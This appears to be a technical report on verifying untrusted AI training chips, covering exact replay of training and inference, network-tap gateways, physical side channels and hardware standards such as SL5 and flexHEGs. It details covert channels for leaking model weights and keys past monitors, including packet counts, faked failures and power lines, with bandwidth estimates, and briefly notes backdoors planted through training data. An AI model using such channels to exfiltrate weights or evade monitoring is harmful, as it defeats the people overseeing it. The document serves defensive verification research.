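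The second part of the study removes the gap with a CPU program that imitates the GPU's circuits and libraries. For example, Cankaya recorded a GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input to its exponential function. Most tests ran the program on separate blocks of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. The program reproduced the feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately, with no differences on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. On the A100 it also reproduced an attention block of 71 million values and a full pass through the model.

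Those results depend on knowing which routine the library used. Every comparison matched with CUTLASS, an open-source library. With cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed library and the usual choice, 37.9 per cent of the outputs of one multiplication differed on an H100 with a text of only 100 tokens, because cuBLAS used a family of routines that Cankaya had not reverse-engineered. On an L40, 37.6 per cent of the outputs of the same multiplication differed at 8,000 tokens. The differences were usually only one or two units in the last binary place, but someone hiding data would put it there.

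Cankaya estimates that three server CPUs could recheck 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens in a day for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, and that the overhead of imitating the GPU would raise this to at least 30 CPUs. The estimate seems optimistic because each CPU would have to work about 500 times faster than *Hawkeye* did on the M4 Pro, and a server CPU has many more cores than the M4 Pro but not 500 times as many.

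### Full training runs

Training is harder to replay than inference because it adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, and a step in which the GPUs combine their results. Both often use atomic additions. *OVIG* (2026) calls bit-exact replay difficult to deploy in optimised training for reasons like this.

Researchers have nevertheless replayed complete runs of small models. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports exact replication of training on three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The trainer computed at higher precision than needed, rounded the results, and told the auditor which way it had rounded the close cases. An auditor looking for hidden data would have to make sure the reported rounding choices couldn't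 carry any.

A second approach fixes the order of every addition in advance. *Verde* (2025) introduced a library called RepOps that does this, but only for work on a single GPU. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a cluster. Their company, Gensyn, trained a 1.61-billion-parameter language model on 48 H100s. The run took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days of active training.

Besides fixing the order of addition, RepOps always rounds twice when multiplying and then adding, because some chips round once and others round twice. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so RepOps makes every other chip do the same. The software computes each random number from the seed and a position, which prevents the kind of hardware fingerprint that DePue found in published weights. It also keeps the training data in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs.

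Gensyn hashed the state at every step, and released the data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun a step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary CPU. Based on the speed the researchers measured on one eight-GPU server, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and almost two and a half years for the whole run. They propose dividing the steps among many independent auditors.

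This is the most relevant evidence for an auditor of training chips, but it comes from the company that built the system. Engineers restarted the run several times and compared the hashes of the repeated steps, which tests repeatability on the same cluster. The paper reports no results from outside auditors, and it describes RepOps as proprietary. If auditors can run the library but not read its code, they have to trust its arithmetic in both the original run and the recomputation.

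Training ran at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary software on the same 48 GPUs, and hashing took another six seconds per step. *Verde* had reported overheads of 200 to 300 per cent in some tests on single GPUs.

Developers may be able to reduce this. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of addition in 27 GPU routines, and 19 of them ran within 10 per cent of their usual speed or better. They also describe how DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 models deterministic end to end, by writing its own multiplication library and replacing atomic additions with sums in a fixed order.

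Deterministic software gives the same result each time on the same kind of machine. An auditor could therefore rerun DeepSeek's steps on the same type of GPU, but results from a different type might not match bit for bit. Nobody appears to have published an exact replay of a leading model's full training run on hardware of another design.

### How many steps to check

The sampling rule for chips also works for training steps. If a million-step run contains 1,000 altered steps (0.1 per cent), 3,000 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Catching rarer alterations takes far more work:

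| Altered steps in a million | Checks for a 95% chance | Share of steps checked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 29,500 | 3% |
| 10 | 259,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 950,000 | 95% |

With 3,000 checks, a single altered step has a 99.7 per cent chance of going undetected. A saboteur may need to alter only one step, for example to write a message into the weights. Donaghy and colleagues make the related point that a handful of training examples can create a backdoor in a model's behaviour.

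The auditor is more likely to catch tampering if she always reruns the last stretch of training before the developer releases the weights. Later training would overwrite most of a message hidden earlier, and she can compare any weights that training doesn't change with their initial values. But a backdoor planted halfway through could survive the rest of training, and she would have no similar shortcut for finding it.

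Saving fewer checkpoints also increases the amount of training the auditor has to rerun. If the developer saves one only every 100 steps, she has to start from the last checkpoint before each step she picks. For 3,000 picks, she would rerun about 14 per cent of the training instead of 0.3 per cent.

Saving every step would avoid this, but it takes a lot of storage. With 16-bit weights and two 32-bit running averages per weight, each checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 700 GB, so a million checkpoints would fill 700 petabytes. *SciCheck* limits the storage by drawing the sample at regular intervals during the run and letting the developer delete the checkpoints the auditor didn't pick. If the auditor drew a sample after every 100 steps, the developer would need about 70 terabytes at a time, plus room for the chosen checkpoints until the auditor had checked them.

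A mismatch doesn't prove sabotage, because manufacturing defects and cosmic rays can change a result at random, as Baker and colleagues note. The auditor can rerun the step on a third machine to find out which result was wrong, but that doesn't tell her why. If she dismisses a mismatch as an accident, she may miss the only alteration that mattered. It would be safer to make the developer repeat the training from the last good checkpoint.

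### Shared flaws and unchecked behaviour

The value of a match depends on how independent the two machines are. If the auditor reruns a step on a second chip of the same design, a Trojan inserted by the designer will respond to the same data with the same wrong answer. A chip from another company is better, although both chips may come from the same factory or contain the same licensed block.

GPUs can also share a software flaw. Yang and colleagues found a logical bug in cuBLAS while reconstructing it from its outputs. Two GPUs using that library could have agreed on a wrong result. The reconstruction matched cuBLAS bit for bit on three types of Nvidia GPU only when they left the bug out of the comparison.

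A CPU program like *Hawkeye* is more independent. It copies the GPU's ordinary rounding but would not copy a Trojan that stayed dormant while the researchers were studying the chip. Because it is slow, it is most useful for rechecking small parts of a training step.

Even with independent hardware, exact replay can't show that a chip did only the declared work. For example, a dishonest operator could add undeclared prompts to a batch. With ordinary software, this often changes the rounding of the declared outputs, so an exact replay may expose it. Cankaya warns that software designed to give the same bits at any batch size removes this evidence. An auditor who cares about undeclared work might therefore prefer ordinary software, even though it is harder to replay.

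A match shows that the outputs she has checked contain no hidden message beyond what the declared program, data and seeds put there. This rules out one of the largest hiding places, but it does not establish the reset claim or most of the exit claim, because the chip may still have kept the training data or sent it out by another route.

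## Guarding every exit from an untrusted chip

An auditor who can't rule out a hidden transmitter in a chip can assume there is one and try to control every path by which data could leave. This requires physical control of the building and trustworthy devices on its network links, but it doesn't require the chip's layout or RTL.

Most research on this is about how rival states could verify agreements on AI. In that setting, the prover owns the data centre and may be hiding undeclared work, while the verifier installs monitors. A developer who distrusts the chips she has bought can use much of the same equipment, but she has more to lose from a small leak.

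### Tapping the network links

A network tap intercepts the data on a cable and gives an inspector a copy or a short record of it. Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to tap the links of a single chip, which carry terabytes per second over proprietary connections. Links between servers carry around 100 GB per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so a tap there would have to take random samples or process the data as it passed.

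Much less data passes between a data centre and the outside world than within it. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping only a data centre's external links would add less than 0.01 per cent to its upfront cost.

For training, a single boundary around the whole cluster makes sense. The chips exchange huge amounts of data with one another at every step, but the cluster needs to send out very little until the run ends. Training data can enter over a one-way optical link, with only a laser at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end. The developer can hold back the finished weights until she has replayed a sample of the steps.

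A simpler option is to limit the speed of the links without analysing what they carry. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a group of 128 chips that communicate freely with one another but can send out only enough data to deliver a language model's answers. That would be too little to train a large model efficiently across several such groups.

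*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports experiments on accelerators in which bandwidth limits distinguished training from inference. MIRI is a US non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper also cites a 2026 prototype from Amodo, an engineering company, that limits the bandwidth of individual server trays. The prototype is one of the few parts of the approach that anyone appears to have built. However, a bandwidth limit that lets a chatbot's answers through cannot stop a chip from leaking something as small as an encryption key.

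### Messages inside permitted traffic

A chip can hide messages in traffic the auditor allows. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway to remove most of the hiding places. Network packets have header fields whose values the sender can choose, and padding the receiver ignores. The gateway overwrites those header fields with random values and the padding with zeros. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them carry no message.

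The number of packets can still carry hidden data. On a link of 100 billion bits per second, a 10-millisecond window has room for about 625,000 small packets. If the chip chooses how many to send, each window can carry up to about 19 bits (log₂ 625,000), or 1,900 bits per second. The order of packets from different connections could carry much more. The paper solves this by having the gateway set both the order of packets and the number per connection.

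Failures can also carry information. A chip can stop an answer early and make it look like a hardware fault. If an answer can have up to 8,000 tokens, the stopping point carries about 13 bits. By the paper's estimate, based on published failure rates, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs has about 96 genuine hardware failures a day. Twenty faked failures could carry a 256-bit key, and an inspector might not notice such a small increase.

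The largest remaining channel is the content of the answers. If the verifier's replay tolerates small rounding differences, the paper estimates that a cluster of that size could leak 40 million bits per second at full capacity. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak through the tapped link in less than three days. The gateway therefore depends on exact replay. A cluster used only for training sends no answers to customers, but its checkpoints also need to be checked by exact replay.

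The gateway does not restrict messages hidden in incoming data, so a trigger in the training data can still reach a hardware Trojan. The gateway may block what the Trojan then sends out.

### A tap that both sides can check

The tap contains chips too. The prover may worry that the verifier will use them to steal secrets, and the verifier may worry that the prover has rigged them. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, describes a system that needs no chip trusted by both sides. Each side relies on its own processors and monitors what the other side's processors send.

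They do this with passive splitters, small optical parts that divide the light in one fibre between two others. A splitter has no processor or software, so both sides can inspect it. In the gateway design, the procedure is:

1. Each side picks a random number and sends the other side a commitment, such as a hash of the number. They then reveal the numbers and combine them. Neither side can control the result, so the gateway can use it to overwrite header fields without giving either side a place to hide a message.
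2. The verifier's processor hashes the contents of each group of packets. The prover stores the original data.
3. The hash passes through the prover's own device, which turns the light into an electrical signal and sends it on as new light at a regular time. This removes any message that the verifier's processor hid in the timing or colour of the light.
4. Splitters let the prover confirm that only correct hashes reach the verifier, and let the verifier's processor confirm that the prover's device did not change them.
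5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover sends the matching data to a closed checking facility, which confirms the hashes and reruns the work.

The checking facility needs fast chips to rerun the work, but both sides may distrust those chips too. In the outline, each side pairs a fast machine with a small, simple device that it trusts. The simple device gives the fast machine the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so the fast machine can't copy it. The simple device then compares the fast machine's answer with the claimed one. The two sides compare their results before anything leaves the facility.

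This kind of design needs guards, honest inspectors and a building with no other way out, so Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* goes too far in saying it needs trust only in physics and basic cryptography. The cross-checks also fail if both sides' devices share a flaw. The checking facility needs stricter shielding than the data centre, because it is where the verifier's processors handle the prover's weights and customer data. It could be as small as three racks, which would make it easier to shield.

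Nobody appears to have built the complete gateway. The paper reports a software simulation that handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at that rate. A red team's attempt to smuggle data past a working gateway would be much more informative.

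### Physical paths around the tap

A tap is of little use if the chips can send data through the walls, the power cables or the cooling pipes. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) tries to list every such path and a way to limit each one. The paper is based on a three-week literature review and did not involve building or testing a system. It asks readers to point out any channels it missed.

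| Path | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 300 kb/s at close range, 100 kb/s through 15 cm of concrete | Measured |
| Ultrasound in air | 800 kb/s at 0.7 m, 180 kb/s at 6 m | Measured with special transmitters |
| Vibration in metal | 17 Mb/s through 63.5 mm of steel | Measured with special transmitters |
| Sound in cooling water | 4 Mb/s through layers of steel and water | Measured across the layers, not along a pipe |
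| Power cables, using software alone | 1 kb/s | Measured |
| Power cables, using a hidden modem | Several Mb/s | Estimated |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kb/s | Estimated |
| Hidden optical fibre that senses vibration | Several Mb/s | Estimated |

Kb/s means thousands of bits per second and Mb/s means millions. Most of the faster methods need hidden equipment, which inspectors might find. The radio channel and the slower power-cable channel need only ordinary parts and malicious software, so MIRI would deal with radio emissions and power lines first.

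People can also carry data out. Smuggling out a single one-terabyte drive per year moves an average of about 250 kb/s, more than the radio channel carried through concrete.

MIRI leaves out some channels because they are too slow to matter for its purpose. For example, researchers have used magnetic fields to send 40 bits per second through a metal enclosure. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key takes 6.4 seconds.

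### How noise limits a channel

MIRI doesn't try to stop every bit. It aims to keep the leakage to a few thousand bits per second, using the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the maximum rate of a noisy channel:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which any sender can transmit reliably, however skilled. *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, *S* is the signal power and *N* is the noise power.

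Suppose the band is 1 GHz wide and the auditor wants to allow no more than 1 kb/s. Then

*S*/*N* = 2^(1,000 / 1,000,000,000) − 1 ≈ 0.0000007

The signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, which is about 62 decibels (dB) below it, since every 10 dB is a factor of ten. If the auditor allowed ten million bits per second over the same band, the signal would only need to be 22 dB below the noise.

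The auditor can lower the ratio by weakening the signal or adding noise. MIRI combines the two in one limit:

*C* ≤ *B* × log₂(1 + *P* × *a* / *J*)

*P* is the strongest signal the sender can produce without inspectors or sensors noticing, *a* is the fraction of the signal that gets through the shielding, and *J* is the power of the added noise.

Sensors have to detect a covert signal despite that noise. The auditor, who generates the noise, can switch it off for brief, unpredictable moments while the sensors take readings, or subtract it from what they receive. MIRI cites an experiment with ordinary radios in which subtraction reduced the noise by 39 dB. But *P* depends on what inspectors and sensors miss, and nobody appears to have measured it in a working data centre.

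The formula also gives full credit for shielding only if the added noise reaches the receiver without passing through the same shield. This condition holds for a receiver in the next rack if each rack has its own noise source and metal separates the racks. But in MIRI's example the noise sources are inside the enclosure, so its walls weaken the noise as well as the signal.

Suppose the signal starts 20 dB below the noise and the shielding blocks 42 dB. In the next rack, the signal could be 62 dB below the noise, as required. Outside the enclosure, it could still be only about 20 dB below, which would allow up to 14 Mb/s over a 1 GHz band. Background noise outside would reduce this rate, as would a second noise source there, but finding out by how much would require testing a prototype.

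### An example enclosure

MIRI's example protects a group of eight racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It combines:

- a sheet-metal enclosure, with at least two right-angled bends in each opening for air, water and cables;
- radio noise sources and antennas inside the enclosure, and metal sheets between the racks;
- filters, added noise and sensors on the power cables;
- air gaps and vibration-damping mounts to block sound in solids;
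- a transparent tank in which the cooling water falls through air, which breaks the path for sound and exposes hidden cables;
- devices controlled by the verifier that receive each optical signal and send it on as new light;
- tempered glass plates under the racks, which shatter if someone drills up from below.

Power cables are among the hardest paths to block, because a filter has to let the supply current through. Commercial filters typically let through a band several kilohertz wide. If that band is 10 kHz wide and a signal in it is 100 times stronger than the noise, one cable can carry about 67 kb/s, and the 64 cables that MIRI counts can carry 4.3 Mb/s. MIRI expects added noise and sensors to cut each cable's rate to tens of bits per second. At 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables would still carry 3.2 kb/s in total.

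MIRI estimates that the materials would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 per group, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of eight racks at $4 million each. The estimate assumes mass production, and MIRI calls it a work in progress because the price of the power filters is uncertain.

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with 72 in each rack, would need about 174 enclosures, for between $6 million and $26 million. That does not include guards or inspections, which could easily cost more than the enclosures. Taking apart ten racks could destroy $40 million of hardware. If 1 per cent of the racks contained a hidden device, a sample of ten would have only about a 10 per cent chance of turning one up, even if inspectors never missed a device in the racks they took apart.

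### What a slow leak can carry

The table shows how long different secrets would take to leak at 5 kb/s, a limit in the range MIRI would tolerate, and at 40 Mb/s, the rate a large cluster's answers could carry without exact replay.

| Secret | Size | Time at 5 kb/s | Time at 40 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.05 seconds | 6 microseconds |
| Training code | 10 MB | 4.4 hours | 2 seconds |
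| Small set of changes that adapts a model to a new task | 100 MB | 1.9 days | 20 seconds |
| 70-billion-parameter model, 8 bits per weight | 70 GB | 3.5 years | 3.9 hours |
| Larger model | 1 TB | 51 years | 2.3 days |

The limit helps prevent the theft of a large model, which may be out of date after three and a half years, but it does almost nothing to protect keys. This also weakens the protection for the weights, because a thief who already has an encrypted copy of them needs only the key. Developers should keep keys that protect stored weights away from the untrusted chips, and change the keys that the chips do need as often as possible.

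The limit also has to apply to the whole site. If each of the 174 groups leaked 5 kb/s and an accomplice could collect all the signals, the total would be 870 kb/s. Leaking the 70-billion-parameter model would then take about a week, provided each group sent a different part of the weights. Shielding the building as well would make the signals harder to collect.

Wiping memory regularly would help against slow leaks, because a chip can't keep sending data it no longer has. The auditor could use a proof of erasure, but this can't cover memory that the vendor has not declared. A weekly wipe would still leave time for a key or the training code to leak.

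### Whom detection deters

MIRI's review and Cankaya's outline both assume a covert adversary, who will exploit any gap but does not want to be caught. Such an adversary has a reason to hold back if

*q* × *L* > *G*

where *q* is the chance of detection, *L* is the loss from being caught and *G* is the expected gain from cheating. If an inspection has a 10 per cent chance of finding a hidden transmitter, the loss has to be more than ten times the gain.

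This assumption makes the defence much easier. An ordinary defender has to stop every attack, but a covert adversary loses if even one attempt fails. The verifier can also keep some of its sensors' capabilities secret, so that the prover can't tell which attempts are safe.

The assumption is reasonable for a state that wants an AI agreement to last and would need to cheat for months to gain much. It is weaker for a state about to leave the agreement, because such a state might accept detection in exchange for one valuable secret.

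Deterrence is weaker still for a developer who suspects that a factory or licensed block has been compromised. The saboteur has already planted the Trojan by the time she installs the chip, so deterrence may come too late. She may also never find out who did it, which makes *L* small. If the Trojan leaks a key in its first second of operation, finding it a month later doesn't undo the damage. She therefore needs shielding and filters that work without the help of deterrence.

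In both settings, a mismatch may come from an accidental fault rather than cheating. If the prover can blame any mismatch on a fault, *q* falls. If the verifier treats every fault as cheating, the agreement may not last. The outline proposes measuring the false alarm rate and agreeing in advance on how to investigate false alarms, but leaves the details open.

Monitoring also covers only the data centres that the verifier knows about, so a prover could do its undeclared work somewhere else. The gateway paper and the outline both treat this as a separate problem, which other methods would have to address.

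### What the SL5 standard asks for

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for protecting AI models from the most capable states. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report. The standard is a preliminary draft that focuses on measures AI companies would need to plan years in advance. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

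Many of the standard's measures resemble MIRI's. It requires a network with no outside connections and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the areas that hold protected weights. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Racks that process protected models need enclosures that weaken signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 dB, a factor of ten billion.

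MIRI says some existing enclosures achieve 100 dB over part of that range, but expects this to be difficult for AI racks because of their airflow, power cables and optical links, so it proposes cheaper enclosures with added noise. A company that followed SL5 would have to solve the harder engineering problem.

The two approaches may also conflict over encryption. SL5 requires accelerators to encrypt the data they exchange, but a tap is most useful when the verifier can eventually check that data. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers working on taps had found possible conflicts with SL5 and discussed ways around them. One option in the gateway paper is to hash the encrypted data and have the prover store the keys for later checks. The prover could hide messages in its choice of keys, so the paper suggests that the prover and verifier generate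 them together.

MIRI says the standard mandates X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical testing of hardware, citing controls SR-10 and SR-5(2). The standard's guidance for SR-5(2) is less demanding. Companies should test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host computer can't read protected memory, that the chip produces valid signed reports about itself, and that it rejects unsigned firmware. X-rays appear in SR-5(2) only as one of many possible methods, in general text that the standard reproduces from NIST, so a requirement to use them would have to come from SR-10.

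Elsewhere, the standard calls for physical inspection and checks for counterfeit parts. These could catch a fake chip or an added component, but a genuine-looking accelerator with a dormant Trojan could pass all three SR-5(2) tests.

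## Designing chips that can be audited

Many of the auditor's obstacles come from choices the vendor made before manufacture. She can't prove that reset works because the vendor keeps the RTL secret, and she can't overwrite the spare memory rows because the chip doesn't expose them. A vendor that wanted its next chip to pass an audit could remove many of these obstacles.

### What to change before manufacture

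| Change | Check it makes possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the RTL and layout | Outsiders can search for triggers, prove reset and compare silicon with the layout | Secrecy, since competitors can study the design |
| Reset every register and clear every memory in hardware | Reset proofs that depend much less on start-up code | Area and power for the wiring |
| Declare all memory and make it writable | A proof of erasure that covers all the declared storage | Secrecy, and the work of replacing stored keys |
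| Make internal state readable | Comparison of every stored bit with a simulation | Security, since a thief could read secrets the same way |
| Use only cells that look different | Detection of swapped cells under a microscope | Slightly more area and delay |
| Put a small trusted part beside the large untrusted one | Complete proofs and images of the small part | Speed, since data has to pass through the small part |

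Publishing the design takes up no chip area and doesn't slow the chip, but the vendor may not be allowed to do it, because the factory owns the drawings of the standard cells and suppliers own the licensed blocks. The vendor could show everything to one auditor in confidence, but that wouldn't help anyone who distrusts the auditor.

A simple circuit that writes zeros to each address in turn would clear 80 GB of memory in about 27 milliseconds at 3,000 GB per second. It would also let the auditor avoid the long start-up loops that slowed Moroze's proofs. Registers are harder to clear because the reset wire has to reach millions of flip-flops.

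Some of the memory to be declared, such as the private memory of firmware processors, holds keys. The vendor would have to erase these keys before the test and install new ones afterwards.

Designers of most large chips already link the flip-flops into long chains so that factory testers can shift the stored bits out. If a chip has 100 million flip-flops in 1,000 chains, and each chain shifts out 100 million bits per second, the auditor could read them all in a millisecond. If a job counter had survived reset, she would see it without having to run 1,000 jobs.

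Vendors usually lock scan chains after testing to protect keys. The auditor could pick samples at random before the vendor locks the rest, although a Trojan might behave differently on an unlocked chip. The chains also show only the flip-flops connected to them, and a factory that added a counter would have no reason to connect it.

Avoiding look-alike cells should add few cells to a design, because the cells in the indistinguishable pairs were rare on the 28 nm chip. The designer would have to avoid both cells in each pair, because the factory could swap in a cell that the design never used. If every replacement needed one extra cell, the chip's cell count would rise by less than 1 per cent. Avoiding these pairs would not stop a factory from drawing its own look-alike cell or altering the doping.

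Keeping the trusted part small reduces the auditor's workload more than any other design choice. At the speed of the 2023 imaging trial, photographing one layer of a 1 mm² security chip would take about 37 hours, compared with 3.4 years for one layer of an 800 mm² accelerator. If the trusted part is a separate chip, the vendor can also make it on an older process, whose features are easier to see.

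### Open security blocks in closed chips

OpenTitan and Caliptra are two prominent attempts to build a small, open, trusted part. Google and the British non-profit lowRISC launched OpenTitan in 2019 as an open design for security chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022 as an open block that designers can build into larger chips, including accelerators.

Both are roots of trust, the parts of a system that start first and check the firmware before it runs. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, Ruiloba Portilla (2025) recommends keeping a root of trust as small and simple as possible. A root of trust in hardware is harder to tamper with than one in firmware, but harder to repair. If someone finds a flaw in an open block, its designers can correct the public RTL, but not the circuits in chips already sold.

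OpenTitan's public RTL made Moroze's reset proof possible, but the proof left out about four-fifths of the design's flip-flops. Caliptra's RTL is also public and allows the same kind of work, but that is not evidence that anyone has completed such a proof.

It is harder to establish which training accelerators contain either design. A company can support Caliptra without putting it in a particular product, so a buyer should ask which version a chip contains and what the vendor changed. Nvidia's H100 came out the year Caliptra was announced. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's confidential-computing mode relies on Nvidia's own security processors and closed firmware. No vendor appears to have published enough evidence for an outsider to confirm that the silicon in a shipped training accelerator matches an open security block.

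Even a perfect match would provide little evidence about the rest of the chip. OpenTitan has roughly 21,500 flip-flops. If an accelerator has 100 million, a complete proof of an OpenTitan block inside it would cover about one in every 4,700 flip-flops. The block could correctly confirm that the accelerator had loaded genuine firmware without detecting a Trojan in the arithmetic units that altered the results.

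A proof over a block's RTL also does not cover physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a well-timed disturbance in the supply voltage can make an unprotected chip accept unauthorised firmware.

### An auditable processor beside the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne propose using a small trusted part without trusting the accelerator. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let AI developers prove they had followed a rule, such as a limit on the computing used to train a model. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the work.

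A flexHEG has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small, open computer that monitors the accelerator, checks its work against agreed rules and signs a certificate if the work complies. The secure enclosure surrounds the processor and the accelerator and protects them from tampering. An enclosure can show that someone has opened it, or it can respond by permanently disabling the accelerator.

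In the most robust version, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, or through a buffer that processor can read. Petrie and Aarne suggest building this into the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and could be supplied by another company. Data that accelerators exchange over separate direct links would not pass through the network card, so those links would need their own checks or have to stay inside the enclosure.

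Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to build trust in the guarantee processor:

- Publish its design and compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips.
- Run its logic on an FPGA, whose regular structure may be easier to inspect. The owner can also rearrange the logic, so that a Trojan planted at the factory can't rely on finding a particular circuit in a particular place.
- Use processors from several manufacturers and compare their outputs. With three, the majority can decide.

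The processor may be larger than this suggests. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units they count on a Blackwell chip. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, so one unit's share is about a billion. A processor with less computing power would be easier to inspect but could recheck less of the work.

The companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes how rival states could oversee production. Inspectors would watch the factory, independent laboratories would test every guarantee processor, and one in 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random, would be tested much more thoroughly. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one of them 63 per cent of the time. But the report notes that stealing a powerful model might take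 only one compromised device, which the sample would miss 99.9 per cent of the time.

The enclosure may be harder to trust than the processor, because engineers can't prove a physical barrier correct the way they can prove logic correct. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM device. An enclosure for accelerators would also have to let out far more heat than those products do. If it destroyed data when opened, it could make audits harder by erasing the hidden state the auditor wants to find.

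Much of this remained unbuilt in 2025. A prototype used detailed power measurements, but the roadmap still listed the tamper-evident enclosure, the trustworthy guarantee processor and the software for automatic checks as future projects. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. Yet they estimated that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer started building the system into new accelerators until those replaced older ones in leading AI development. Parts added to existing machines could be ready sooner but would be easier to circumvent. Nobody appears to have demonstrated the complete system since.

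Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of up to 1 or 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent with high-level support. They do not estimate what each change would cost.

### Shared trust or cross-checks

Cankaya, whose outline describes the two-sided network tap, thinks researchers should put much less effort into processors and accelerators that two rival states can both trust. Instead, each side should use devices it trusts and check the other's results.

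The best reason to cross-check the two sides' processors is that it doesn't require proof that either chip has no hidden flaw. If one side's processor gives a false result, comparing it with the other's will reveal the error, unless the two share a flaw. The two sides could also monitor accelerators already in use, without waiting for new chips.

Each side still needs a processor that it can trust on its own, which is difficult to get. Cankaya notes that even a network tap needs a complex signal processor to turn light into bits, and that securing the supply chain for one takes years. Using several devices from different suppliers reduces the risk from a compromised device but doesn't remove it.

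The best reason to use flexHEGs is that they could prevent a violation instead of revealing it later. A guarantee processor could block a forbidden job, and it would stay with the accelerator even if someone moved the accelerator to a secret data centre, whereas a network tap monitors only the links where inspectors install it. Cankaya would reply that this protection is of little use until both sides can trust the processor and the enclosure, and that accelerators already in use have neither.

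Aarne and Petrie also consider giving each accelerator two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ, which would move Cankaya's cross-check inside the server. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs. Placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's might achieve this. Aarne and Petrie think an increase in overhead from, say, 5 to 10 per cent would be tolerable.

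If the accelerator locks whenever the two blocs' processors disagree, either bloc could shut it down by having its processor send a wrong answer. Beijing's complaint about the H20 was partly about remote shutdown, so China might object to this design even if every part worked as described. A majority vote among three processors would avoid the problem, but the blocs would have to agree on a third supplier that neither could influence.

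Cankaya's case is stronger for accelerators already in data centres. An auditable processor would be more useful for rules about what chips may do in future, if states had enough time to design and inspect it. A developer who distrusts only her accelerator supplier has an easier problem than the one either proposal addresses, because nobody else has to trust her solution. She can buy a network card or gateway from a company she trusts.

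### Thirty years of warhead inspections

Nuclear arms control is a useful test case for whether rivals can build electronics that both trust. An inspector can check whether an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements could reveal how the warhead works. Since the late 1980s, researchers have worked on information barriers, which take the measurements privately and show the inspector only whether the object passed.

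The warhead's owner, or host, has to be sure that the barrier doesn't leak the measurements, and the inspector has to be sure that it contains no hidden switch that makes a fake warhead pass. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that after 30 years of research no system had satisfied both sides.

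Most designers aimed for simplicity but didn't achieve it. One American system used five computers, and a later one ran a version of Windows XP. Britain and Norway jointly developed a simpler device with open software and published circuit diagrams, but it still used a modern microcontroller.

Under their nuclear arms treaties, the United States and Russia did not measure warheads directly but counted them through the missiles and bombers that carried them (Yan and Glaser, 2015, *Nuclear Warhead Verification*). Inspectors under New START, which expired in February 2026, could use simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. They tested the counters mostly by checking for a response to a known source.

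Cankaya's draft cites this history and quotes an unnamed review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The source of the quotation is unconfirmed, but it may be Yan and Glaser's article. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) cites that article for a similar claim, that current inspection methods can't rule out undeclared logic among millions of transistors.

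A 2015 review is too old to establish what inspectors can do now. The blind trial by Puschner and colleagues has since shown that microscopy can find most changes on fairly large chips, but finding most changes doesn't prove that none remain. The quoted sentence still seems right for complex chips, whichever review it came from.

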